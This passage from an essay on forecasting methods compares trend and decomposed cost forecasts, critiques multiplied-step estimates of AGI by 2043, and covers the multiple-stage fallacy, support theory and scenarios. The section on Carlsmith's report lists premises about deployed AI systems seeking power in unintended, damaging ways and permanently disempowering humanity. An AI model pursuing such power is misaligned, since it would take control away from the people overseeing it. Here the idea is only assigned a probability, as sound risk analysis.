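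Some technology forecasts have been too optimistic, however. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, point out that forecasters overestimated how far the cost of nuclear power would fall. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, reported moderate cost increases in solar and onshore wind projects and warned against relying on a single optimistic projection. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected hydrogen to get cheaper than it did. So a forecaster can't correct a technology forecast simply by assuming more progress than the experts do.

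### Using a model is not the same as splitting into parts

A forecast can use judgement or data, and it can treat the technology as a whole or in parts. These results therefore don't necessarily favour decomposed forecasts, even though trends and decomposed forecasts both involve a calculation. Here are the four combinations for the price of a solar panel in 2030.

| | As a whole | In parts |
|---|---|---|
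| Judgement | An expert names a price for the panel | An expert names a price for each component and adds them |
| Data | An analyst extends the past price of panels | An analyst extends the past price of each component and adds them |

Meng and colleagues compared experts and models that both forecast the cost of a whole technology, so the models' better results are evidence that forecasts based on data are more accurate than those based on judgement. Testing whether decomposed forecasts are more accurate than holistic ones would require comparing a cost forecast for a whole solar panel with one built from its components, using the same source of numbers for both. Armstrong and colleagues favoured decomposed models, but they class Moore's law as a model that extends a trend without explaining it, so even in their terms a model can do well without being decomposed.

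Wright's law is a partial exception, because anyone using it to forecast the cost in a particular year must also forecast production, and the result combines two estimates by a rule. The extra estimate doesn't seem to have made forecasts much more accurate, since Gambhir and colleagues cite tests by Nagy and colleagues as evidence that time predicts cost about as well as production does. When production doubles at regular intervals, predicting cost from time or from production gives the same curve.

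Engineering assessments, also called bottom-up models, are properly decomposed cost forecasts. Engineers build them from the costs of materials, equipment, processing and finance because, as Gambhir and colleagues explain, each component may be easier to estimate than the finished technology. But an assessment can't show how a component's cost will change, so engineers still need an expert's forecast or a trend for each one.

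Forecasting each component separately could be more accurate when some components get cheaper faster than others. Suppose a machine costs $100, of which $60 is for electronics that get 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and $40 is for steel that never gets cheaper. The first doubling cuts the total by 12%. An analyst who extends that 12% trend for ten doublings forecasts a price of $28. An analyst who treats the components separately forecasts $6 for the electronics and $40 for the steel, or $46 in total, which is correct if the steel stays at $40.

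But engineers may find a way to use less steel, or none. Gambhir and colleagues warn that an engineering assessment can tie a forecaster to the current design's components and rule out more radical changes. A trend in total cost includes the effects of past redesigns, and extending it assumes that engineers will keep finding new ones. Moore's law has held through several such changes in the underlying hardware. The better approach therefore depends on whether the expensive component is unavoidable, and people who know the current design best may be too quick to think it is.

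The choice of structure also affects the forecast, as it does when forecasters combine dates. *The structure of technological learning* applies several defensible models to the cost of electrolysis plants, treating the cells, the rest of the plant and the construction work separately. The models give materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate. One reason is that a learning rate is the fall in cost for each doubling of experience, and analysts have to decide whether a plant built in China adds to the experience of a builder in Germany.

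A fair test of splitting a forecast into parts would check forecasts from engineering assessments and from trends in total cost against what the same technologies later cost. In 2021 Gambhir and colleagues wrote that research so far had focused on comparing the results of different methods, which shows how far the methods disagree but not which one is more accurate.

### Kurzweil's trends and the Dartmouth plan

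One of Armstrong and colleagues' case studies covers a forecaster who relied on trends, and another covers a group that listed the parts of the problem. The forecaster, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, mostly by extending exponential trends in computing and judging how people would use the results. Armstrong and colleagues broke the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers assessed in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

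| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers found the predictions at least weakly true in about 43% of their assessments. One person supplied almost a third of the assessments, but averaging each volunteer's results separately changed the figures by only about a percentage point. A second group of volunteers, working without randomisation, was harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false. In the reviews Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

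Armstrong and colleagues thought their rounded figure of 42% was impressive because many of the predictions were specific, such as the prediction that people would link idle computers over the internet into a machine with the computing capacity of a human brain. Nobody else made forecasts on the same 172 statements, so it is hard to say how impressive the figure was. They also concluded that readers should trust Kurzweil's model more than his judgement, given how generously he marked himself. That seems sensible, but the score combines his trends with his guesses about how people would use the technology, so it doesn't show which did better.

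The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 made a decomposed forecast. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people work on AI for two months in the summer of 1956. They were as expert as anyone could be at the time. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They divided the problem into using language, forming concepts, solving problems that only people could then solve, and self-improvement, and they sketched simple models for some of these. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of them by the end of the summer. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, but all the tasks proved far harder than the organisers suggested.

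The organisers gave no separate time for each part and no rule for combining them, so the proposal was not a full decomposed forecast. Its failure is better evidence of how one mistake can affect every part. The organisers seem to have believed that if they could formally describe a little of something like language, they could describe all of it. They made the same mistake about the other items on the list, so a longer list would only have contained more underestimates.

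The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did better in 1965 by looking at the field as a whole. He noticed that AI researchers tended to have an early success, make large claims and then get stuck, and he correctly predicted that their optimism would fade again. But he was too pessimistic when he suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits. Armstrong and colleagues picked these cases because they were famous, and a plan that was broken down well and finished a few years late would probably not have become famous.

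## Multiplying the probabilities of required steps

The Dartmouth organisers listed parts of their problem but had no rule for combining them. When a forecaster wants the probability that a technology will exist by a certain year, the usual rule is multiplication. The forecaster lists everything that has to happen, gives each step a probability and multiplies them. With three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

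Every probability after the first is conditional: it assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a builder thinks the cabinets have an 80% chance of arriving by Friday, and that if they do, the fitter has a 90% chance of coming on Monday. The chance of both is 72%. The formula is always true, so a forecast that uses it can be wrong only because of the steps chosen or the probabilities assigned to them.

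### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

The best-known use of this method on human-level AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and stressed that it is a high bar. The definition excludes AI that beats people at everything but costs more, as well as cheap AI with gaps in its abilities. They listed five things that people must achieve by 2043 and five disasters or delays that people must avoid.

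| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
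| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The cost requirement lowers the joint probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that running an AGI for $25 an hour would require combined software and hardware gains of at least 100,000-fold.

They gave faster learning only a 40% chance because people take years to learn a job. An AGI invented in 2038 that learned at human speed would still be in training in 2043. AI can master the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game and score the result, so the AI can play millions of games against itself. Driving is harder to learn this way because simulated roads only partly match real ones. Mistakes on real roads are expensive, so companies have to run fleets of cars and pay people to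 supervise them.

Algorithms got 60% because twenty years is a short time, easier problems have taken longer, and AI researchers have often been overconfident. Robots are on the list because "nearly all valuable tasks" includes physical work, and chips and power are on it because factories and power stations take years to build. The figure for war is low mostly because the industry depends on chips from Taiwan.

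The 0.4% estimate depends heavily on the 2043 deadline, since the same paper gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% by 2043 would take unreasonably high probabilities. The probabilities of ten steps must average about 79% to multiply to 10%, and more than 91% to multiply to 41%. If the 2100 figure rests on the same ten steps, high probabilities can't be unreasonable in themselves, and the case for 0.4% depends on how much people can do in twenty years.

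### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has argued that this method can make almost anything look improbable. His example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

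A low figure in August may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised when Trump won. The clearer mistake was in the probabilities for the later stages. A candidate who has got through the first four is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher too. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of his original model collecting delegates, rather than a Trump who had already beaten expectations for months. He also thought that people who know they should make this adjustment still adjust too little, because imagining a success changes their minds less than seeing one.

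People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to write 95% even when 95% is correct. Small understatements compound when the probabilities are multiplied, as the next table shows.

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Seven steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 48% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 21% | 11% |
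| 70% | 34% | 8% | 3% |

With seven steps, a forecaster who writes 80% for each when 90% is correct gets a total of 21% instead of 48%. A longer list makes this worse. If someone splits a 70% step in two, each half needs about 84% to leave the total unchanged, and few people check that it does. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

The list can also include steps that aren't required, or leave out other routes to the same end. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake, in which forecasters make an event look too likely by adding up many ways it could happen.

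### When the steps share a cause

Conditional probabilities are hardest to judge when one hidden fact affects every step. Suppose a technology needs five steps, each with a 70% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Now suppose instead that the problem is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that each step has a 95% chance if it is easy and 45% if it is hard. Each step on its own still has a 70% chance, but the chance of all five is much higher:

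0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ = 0.40

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer, about 40%, if the forecaster gets them right. The first step has a 70% chance. If it succeeds, the problem is more likely to be the easy kind, so the second step has a 79% chance, and the next three have 86%, 90% and 93% as each earlier step succeeds. A forecaster who wrote 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 78% would be adjusting in the right direction but by too little, and would get only 22%.

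Treating steps as independent when success in one makes the others more likely always makes the joint probability too low, whereas correlated errors in quantities can make their product too high or too low. The size of this underestimate depends on how strongly the steps are correlated, which is hard to know for a technology nobody has built.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that people should never use the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology", seems too strong. Silver's article is one case, and it became famous because it failed. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* describes the arguments that multiplication reliably gives low answers as conceptual. Nobody in that debate has measured the bias on a large set of settled technology forecasts.

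### Replies to the 0.4%

Critics of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the first five steps in the pair's forecast had a shared cause. The same progress in AI could produce better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots, and would also raise demand for chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already allowed for this by multiplying conditional probabilities. They said they would have given some steps far lower probabilities without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

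It is hard to tell whether they allowed for enough. The 16% for running costs applies to a world that already has the algorithms and a way to train AGIs faster than people learn. AI research has gone very well in that world, so one might expect costs to have fallen a lot too.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the main disagreement was about AI that automates research and development, which he expected to bring AGI much sooner. A reply under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the paper, pointed out that an AGI can't help build the computers needed to train it. Only earlier systems can, and experience with those suggested no sudden jump in how fast people build chip factories and power plants. This is a fair point about the first AGI, but the pair also expected expensive AGI to exist for quite some time before the transformative kind.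 During that time, it could work on making itself cheaper and designing robots.

The probabilities for war and regulation also have problems. If chip production has already grown massively, much of it has probably moved outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. One of the pair accepted that they may have relied too heavily on where chips are made today. And if the first five steps have already happened, strict regulation is less likely to have been in force. But raising both factors from 70% to 90% to correct for this only increases the result from 0.4% to 0.7%.

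A more damaging objection is that the list contains events that could knock the world off course for AGI but none that could put it back on. One critic suggested three of the second kind: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being enough. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The first five steps multiply to about 1% and the five derailments leave a 38% chance of staying on course, so:

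0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14%

That is about 35 times the original answer. Even with a 1% chance for each of the three events, the result is about 3%. The critic made up these numbers as an illustration, and one of the pair called including such events very reasonable. So the 0.4% depends heavily on the assumption that nothing outside the list could help, and is far less certain than it looks.

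### What events up to late 2026 change

Advances since 2023 bear most directly on the first step, finding the algorithms. AI has gone from struggling with competition mathematics to helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a 40% chance that nobody completes this step by 2043 looks high. But raising the step's probability from 60% to 100% increases the product only to 0.7%.

Those advances are weaker evidence about fast learning. Lean can check a proof automatically, so mathematics resembles Go, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already agreed that AI learns quickly. They doubted that it would learn quickly where feedback is slow or expensive, and named driving, radiology, robots and chip output as signs to watch. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so AI can learn at least one physical job. But Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, so AI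 took longer to learn to drive than a teenager does.

AI companies' rapid revenue growth makes it easier to pay for chips and power, but it doesn't show that factories can be built fast enough. Proofs and programming benchmarks are barely relevant to robots.

The five derailments also have less time to happen. If their combined risk were spread evenly over twenty years and none had occurred in the first four, the chance of avoiding all of them would rise from 38% to about 46%. The risk of regulation is unlikely to be spread evenly, since governments have more reason to act as AI becomes more capable.

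Someone who now treated the first three steps as certain, and kept the other probabilities the same, would get about 10%. Much of the remaining disagreement would be about robots, factories and politics, which the tests in mathematics and programming don't measure. A forecast of 0.4% will look very bad if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, but its absence would barely distinguish 0.4% from 10%, because both forecasts give its arrival a low probability.

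### Do direct judgements come out too high?

When multiplication gives a lower probability than a direct judgement, the direct judgement may have been too high. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, yet people often judge it to be higher, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* uses the example of Kamala Harris becoming the next US president. Joe Biden being removed from office and Harris succeeding him can't be more likely than Harris becoming the next president, because it is only one of the ways she could do so.

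Forecasters make this mistake too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second group's event was less likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

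Maya Bar-Hillel, in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), found a similar error with no story involved. She let people choose between bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 48%. They seem to have started from 90% and not lowered their estimate enough.

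So a forecaster who lists seven likely steps and then estimates intuitively how likely they all are to happen will probably overestimate, and multiplying the steps' probabilities would correct that. It is less clear that a plain question about human-level AI by 2043 leads to the same error, because it contains no steps or story. At the conference, the group asked the plain question gave the lower estimate. Bar-Hillel's draws were also independent, whereas the steps towards a technology probably share causes, so an estimate that would be too high for marbles could be about right for AI. Wright, Saunders and Ayton's experiment also showed that people don't always overestimate the probability of combined events.

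### Carlsmith's calculation of a risk

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used the same method in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that also make plans and understand what power would let them do.

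| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, very damaging ways | 65% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% |
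| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, records that Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy explained why its probability estimate was so low. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real concern but still wanted to split the claim into premises, because a single overall judgement can hide how many things have to be true at once. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also with premises about things going well. He acknowledged that this did not solve the problem that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

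Reversing the argument tests how much of an answer comes from the framing. Suppose a forecaster gives every step a probability of 60%. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, the forecaster gets a 5% risk of catastrophe. If safety requires six things to go right, the forecaster gets a 5% chance of safety, and so a 95% risk of catastrophe. A gap that large shows that the answers depend mostly on which steps were listed. Like the gap between a direct and a calculated answer, it doesn't show which answer to believe.

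In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. He thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. He multiplied the conditional probabilities of three premises, 85%, 95% and 95%, to get about 77%. Carlsmith also multiplied conditional probabilities, so the fifteenfold gap between their estimates comes entirely from their choice of premises and the probabilities they assigned.

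## Listing alternative pathways and writing scenarios

Adding a required step to a forecast lowers the calculated probability, while adding an alternative pathway raises it. A forecast that counts several pathways therefore gives an earlier date than one that follows a single pathway. Nick Bostrom used this reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists his five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of human brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom argued that having several routes makes it more likely that people will reach superintelligence by at least one of them.

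That much is hard to dispute, since an extra route can't make success less likely. But it may not make success much more likely either. Suppose that by some year AI has a 40% chance of getting there, emulation 10%, and the other three 5%, 3% and 2%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.51

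The four extra routes add 11 percentage points, more than half of which comes from emulation. Extra routes change a forecast most when several are about equally far along. In late 2026, AI is so far ahead of the other four that including them would hardly change the forecast date for superintelligence.

### Shared obstacles and missing routes

The calculation also assumes that the routes fail for separate reasons. Suppose instead that every route needs much cheaper computing, which has a 60% chance of arriving by 2060, and that if it arrives, each route has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route then has a 30% chance overall. The table shows the result of treating those 30% chances as independent.

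| Number of routes | Total if treated as independent | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

However many routes the forecaster adds, the correct total never exceeds 60%.

Bostrom's routes share obstacles. Emulation needs enough computing power to run the model of a brain. One way he considered to reach AI, repeating evolution inside a computer, needs so much that his rough calculation put it out of reach for a century. Slow hardware progress would delay both. Some routes also overlap. AI researchers might borrow a few insights from the brain or copy it more closely, and a close enough copy is an emulation. A forecaster who treats brain-inspired AI and emulation as independent routes therefore counts much of the same neuroscience twice.

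Experts disagree about which routes belong on the list. Müller and Bostrom asked survey participants which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them pick more than one. Whole brain emulation was picked by 46% of the participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of those who answered from the 100 most cited AI researchers.

Leaving out a route causes the opposite error, making the probability too low and the date too late. The summary of Bostrom's book describes three ways of reaching AI: repeating evolution, copying the brain, and starting with a modest AI that improves itself. Today's leading models came from a different route, training large neural networks on huge amounts of human writing. A forecaster who combined separate estimates for the three would have missed this route, but one who estimated "AI" as a whole might not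 have, because the broad category includes routes nobody has thought of yet.

### The branches people don't see

A forecaster can try to cover missing routes by adding "some other way" to the list. *Fault Trees*, a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, suggests that people give this item far too little probability. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, and the one in the experiment covered reasons a car won't start.

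College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the named branches. The researchers told every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers.

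| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
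| What "all other" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. People who saw that pruned tree attributed only 6 percentage points more to "all other problems", about a sixth of the missing amount. With the second pruned tree, the increase was a little more than a quarter of the amount missing from that tree. People assigned the rest to the branches they could see.

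The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. On the first pruned tree, the mechanics gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but 44.1% would have matched the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since they moved about 40% of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems", although only 29 mechanics took part.

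Nobody compared the answers with records of real breakdowns, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. Even with the full tree, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery and mechanics attributed 41%, so at least one group's estimate was far from the true share.

In a follow-up study closer to forecasting, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of all kinds less likely than people who saw the full tree did. By the same logic, someone who reads a short list of routes to human-level AI will probably give it a lower chance than someone who reads a long list.

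*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the small "all other" figure. People might not think of causes that they can't see on the page. They might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and count an ignition fault under "other engine problems", for example. Or they might assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. The results supported the first two explanations but not the third. The first is worrying for technology forecasts, because drivers have at least heard of the ignition, while forecasters can't think of a route that no one has invented.

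A record of past outcomes doesn't have this weakness, because it includes failures that nobody had listed. Slovic and colleagues note that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams. The engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, were certain they had solved the problems they met during construction. The 1 in 300 rate would have been a useful correction, even though it contains no information about that dam. Human-level AI and brain emulation have no such record, so forecasters have to guess how much to allow for unlisted routes.

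### Why the cases add up to more than the whole

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is A's share of their combined support:

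P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Replacing a description with a list of its cases is called unpacking. If H is a general description and H₁ and H₂ are the cases it covers, the theory holds that:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

For example, suppose that the first human-level machine must come by route A, B or C, which have support of 3, 2 and 2. Suppose that "some other route" has support of 3 whenever the question doesn't name the other two. Someone asked only about A will answer 3/(3 + 3) = 50%. Someone asked only about B, or only about C, will answer 2/(2 + 3) = 40%. The three answers total 130%, although only one route can be first. If the question about A also names B and C, the answer falls to 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 43%.

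Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found an even larger excess among doctors. They told 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack, and asked each physician for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These outcomes can't overlap, but their probabilities added up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

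The excess appears when the alternative is a group of cases that the question doesn't name. It did not appear when the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half for the chance that the man would survive his stay and half for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%, so people don't simply exaggerate the chance of whatever a question is about.

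Support theory predicts that a forecaster's probabilities for "yes" and "no" will total about 100% on a two-answer question such as "Will human-level AI exist by 2040?" But the split should depend on which answer the forecaster has unpacked into specific scenarios. Listing ways to succeed will raise the probability given to "yes", and listing things that could go wrong will lower it. This could explain part of the gap between forecasters who list conditions for catastrophe and those who list conditions for safety.

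Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described in similar detail. They asked 59 doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. When the list of possible diagnoses named only gastroenteritis and one other, the doctors gave gastroenteritis a 31% probability. When the list named three more, they gave it 16%. A forecaster can apply this recommendation by describing the ways AI progress could stall in as much detail as the ways it could succeed.

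Unpacking an event can lower its judged probability as well as raise it. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which it often lowered the probability, especially when people already had the details in mind. The extra detail made the event harder to take in, and people seem to have treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

Giving each route its own probability can also make an outcome seem less likely. In an experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from fleas. Some then read about seven kinds of flea that carried it, with small probabilities that added up to 58%. These people rated infection as less likely than people who saw only the total. The researchers think people come closer to averaging the small probabilities than adding them.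 In other experiments, adding another unlikely route made an outcome seem less likely even though it raised the actual probability.

So the effect of a list depends on what the forecaster does next. A forecaster who judges each route alone and adds up the probabilities will probably get too high a total, while one who writes a small probability beside each route and then judges the total by feel may get one that is too low. Calculating the total prevents the second mistake but not the first. These experiments involved cars, patients and fleas rather than dates decades away, but support theory depends on how vaguely people picture the alternatives, and people have only a very vague picture of how a technology might arrive in 2060.

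### Scenarios as stories

To write scenarios, consultants ask clients to imagine several very different futures and tell a full story for each. Businesses and governments have used scenarios for half a century, partly to counter overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time.

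The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts imagined different futures for the Japanese economy and different ways Canada might break up. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

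Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but would restore the original forecasts only if the exercise had raised every probability in the same proportion, which is unlikely. Tetlock's explanation was that vivid images and plausible plots make it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind, so the most vivid stories probably gained the most.

Tetlock called open-minded, self-critical experts foxes, and experts who held rigidly to a doctrine hedgehogs. LeCompte notes in a review of the book that foxes consistently forecast better over the twenty years of Tetlock's research. However, the scenario exercises did the most harm to the forecasts of foxes who specialised in the country concerned, while hedgehogs benefited from dismissing the stranger stories.

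Accuracy fell partly because Canada stayed together, and any exercise that makes change seem more likely will score badly when little changes. Most forecasters gave too low a probability to fast progress on recent AI benchmarks, so the same exercise might have improved their scores there. But it would have done so by raising their forecasts, without helping them tell likely futures from unlikely ones.

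In a later experiment, Phadnis and colleagues (2014) asked experts to judge long-range investments in their own field, and found that working through several scenarios didn't change their overall confidence. Experts judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it proved useful, and less favourably after one in which it didn't. After using several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments. That may be the best use of scenarios, because a flexible plan can do well without anyone knowing which scenario is right. But the result also suggests that whoever picks the scenarios can influence a forecast.

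Scenario training can teach forecasters to avoid inflated totals. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes an experiment by the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team that Tetlock helped to lead. The project gave some forecasters less than an hour a year of training in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the scenario course taught people to look for the drivers of events, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Tetlock's experts on Canada broke that last rule. Collins calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. But the scenario course taught several habits at once, so a gain from it would not show that the scenarios themselves had helped.

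### Scenarios as random runs

Some forecasters also use "scenario" for one run of a computer simulation. The computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a range the forecaster specified, calculates when the technology would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs produce human-level AI by 2040, the forecast is a 30% chance by then. Anders Sandberg's model of when brain emulation will arrive works this way. A written story such as AI 2027, which follows one imagined course of AI progress, is more like a single run that its authors chose by hand.

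Random runs avoid the problem Tetlock found. Each run has one outcome, so the shares of runs with each outcome always add up to 100%, and a memorable run counts no more than a dull one. A simulation can also account for shared obstacles. In the cheap computing example, the program would determine at random, once per run, whether cheap computing arrives, and apply the result to every route. With five routes, about 58% of runs would then succeed. If the program determined this separately for each route, the figure would be 83%, and more runs wouldn't correct the error.

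Thousands of simulated futures all follow from the same few assumptions, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence. People choose those assumptions, including the ranges, and a forecaster who has just read a gripping story about AI arriving early may well enter earlier dates.

### When branches help and when they inflate

Listing pathways is most useful to forecasters who would otherwise have considered only one. Someone who in 2014 had estimated when superintelligence would arrive by considering only brain emulation would have ignored the route that is now far ahead. The benefit to a holistic forecaster is less certain, because a question about human-level AI by any means already covers every route. Splitting that question into separate routes will usually raise the estimated probability, which helps only if the original estimate was too low.

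Long lists of unlikely routes inflate the total probability most. Suppose a forecaster lists twenty independent routes and gives each a 2% chance because anything smaller feels overconfident. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 33%. If each route's true chance is 0.2%, the total should be about 4%. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance for something that has never happened, so a useful check is to estimate the minor routes as a group as well and compare the two answers.

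Before counting alternative routes, forecasters should also estimate how likely it is that a shared obstacle blocks all of them. Several kinds of microscope might one day scan a whole brain, but whether any of them would be enough for emulation depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The physicist Richard Jones argues that it would have to simulate the brain's molecules, and that this is infeasible. If he is right, having more kinds of microscope does not make emulation more likely.

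## Forecasts of whole brain emulation

How much detail an emulation needs is also the first unknown in the two best-known attempts to plan and date the technology, both from the Future of Humanity Institute. One is a roadmap that divides emulation into parts, and the other is a statistical model that estimates dates for those parts.

### The 2008 roadmap

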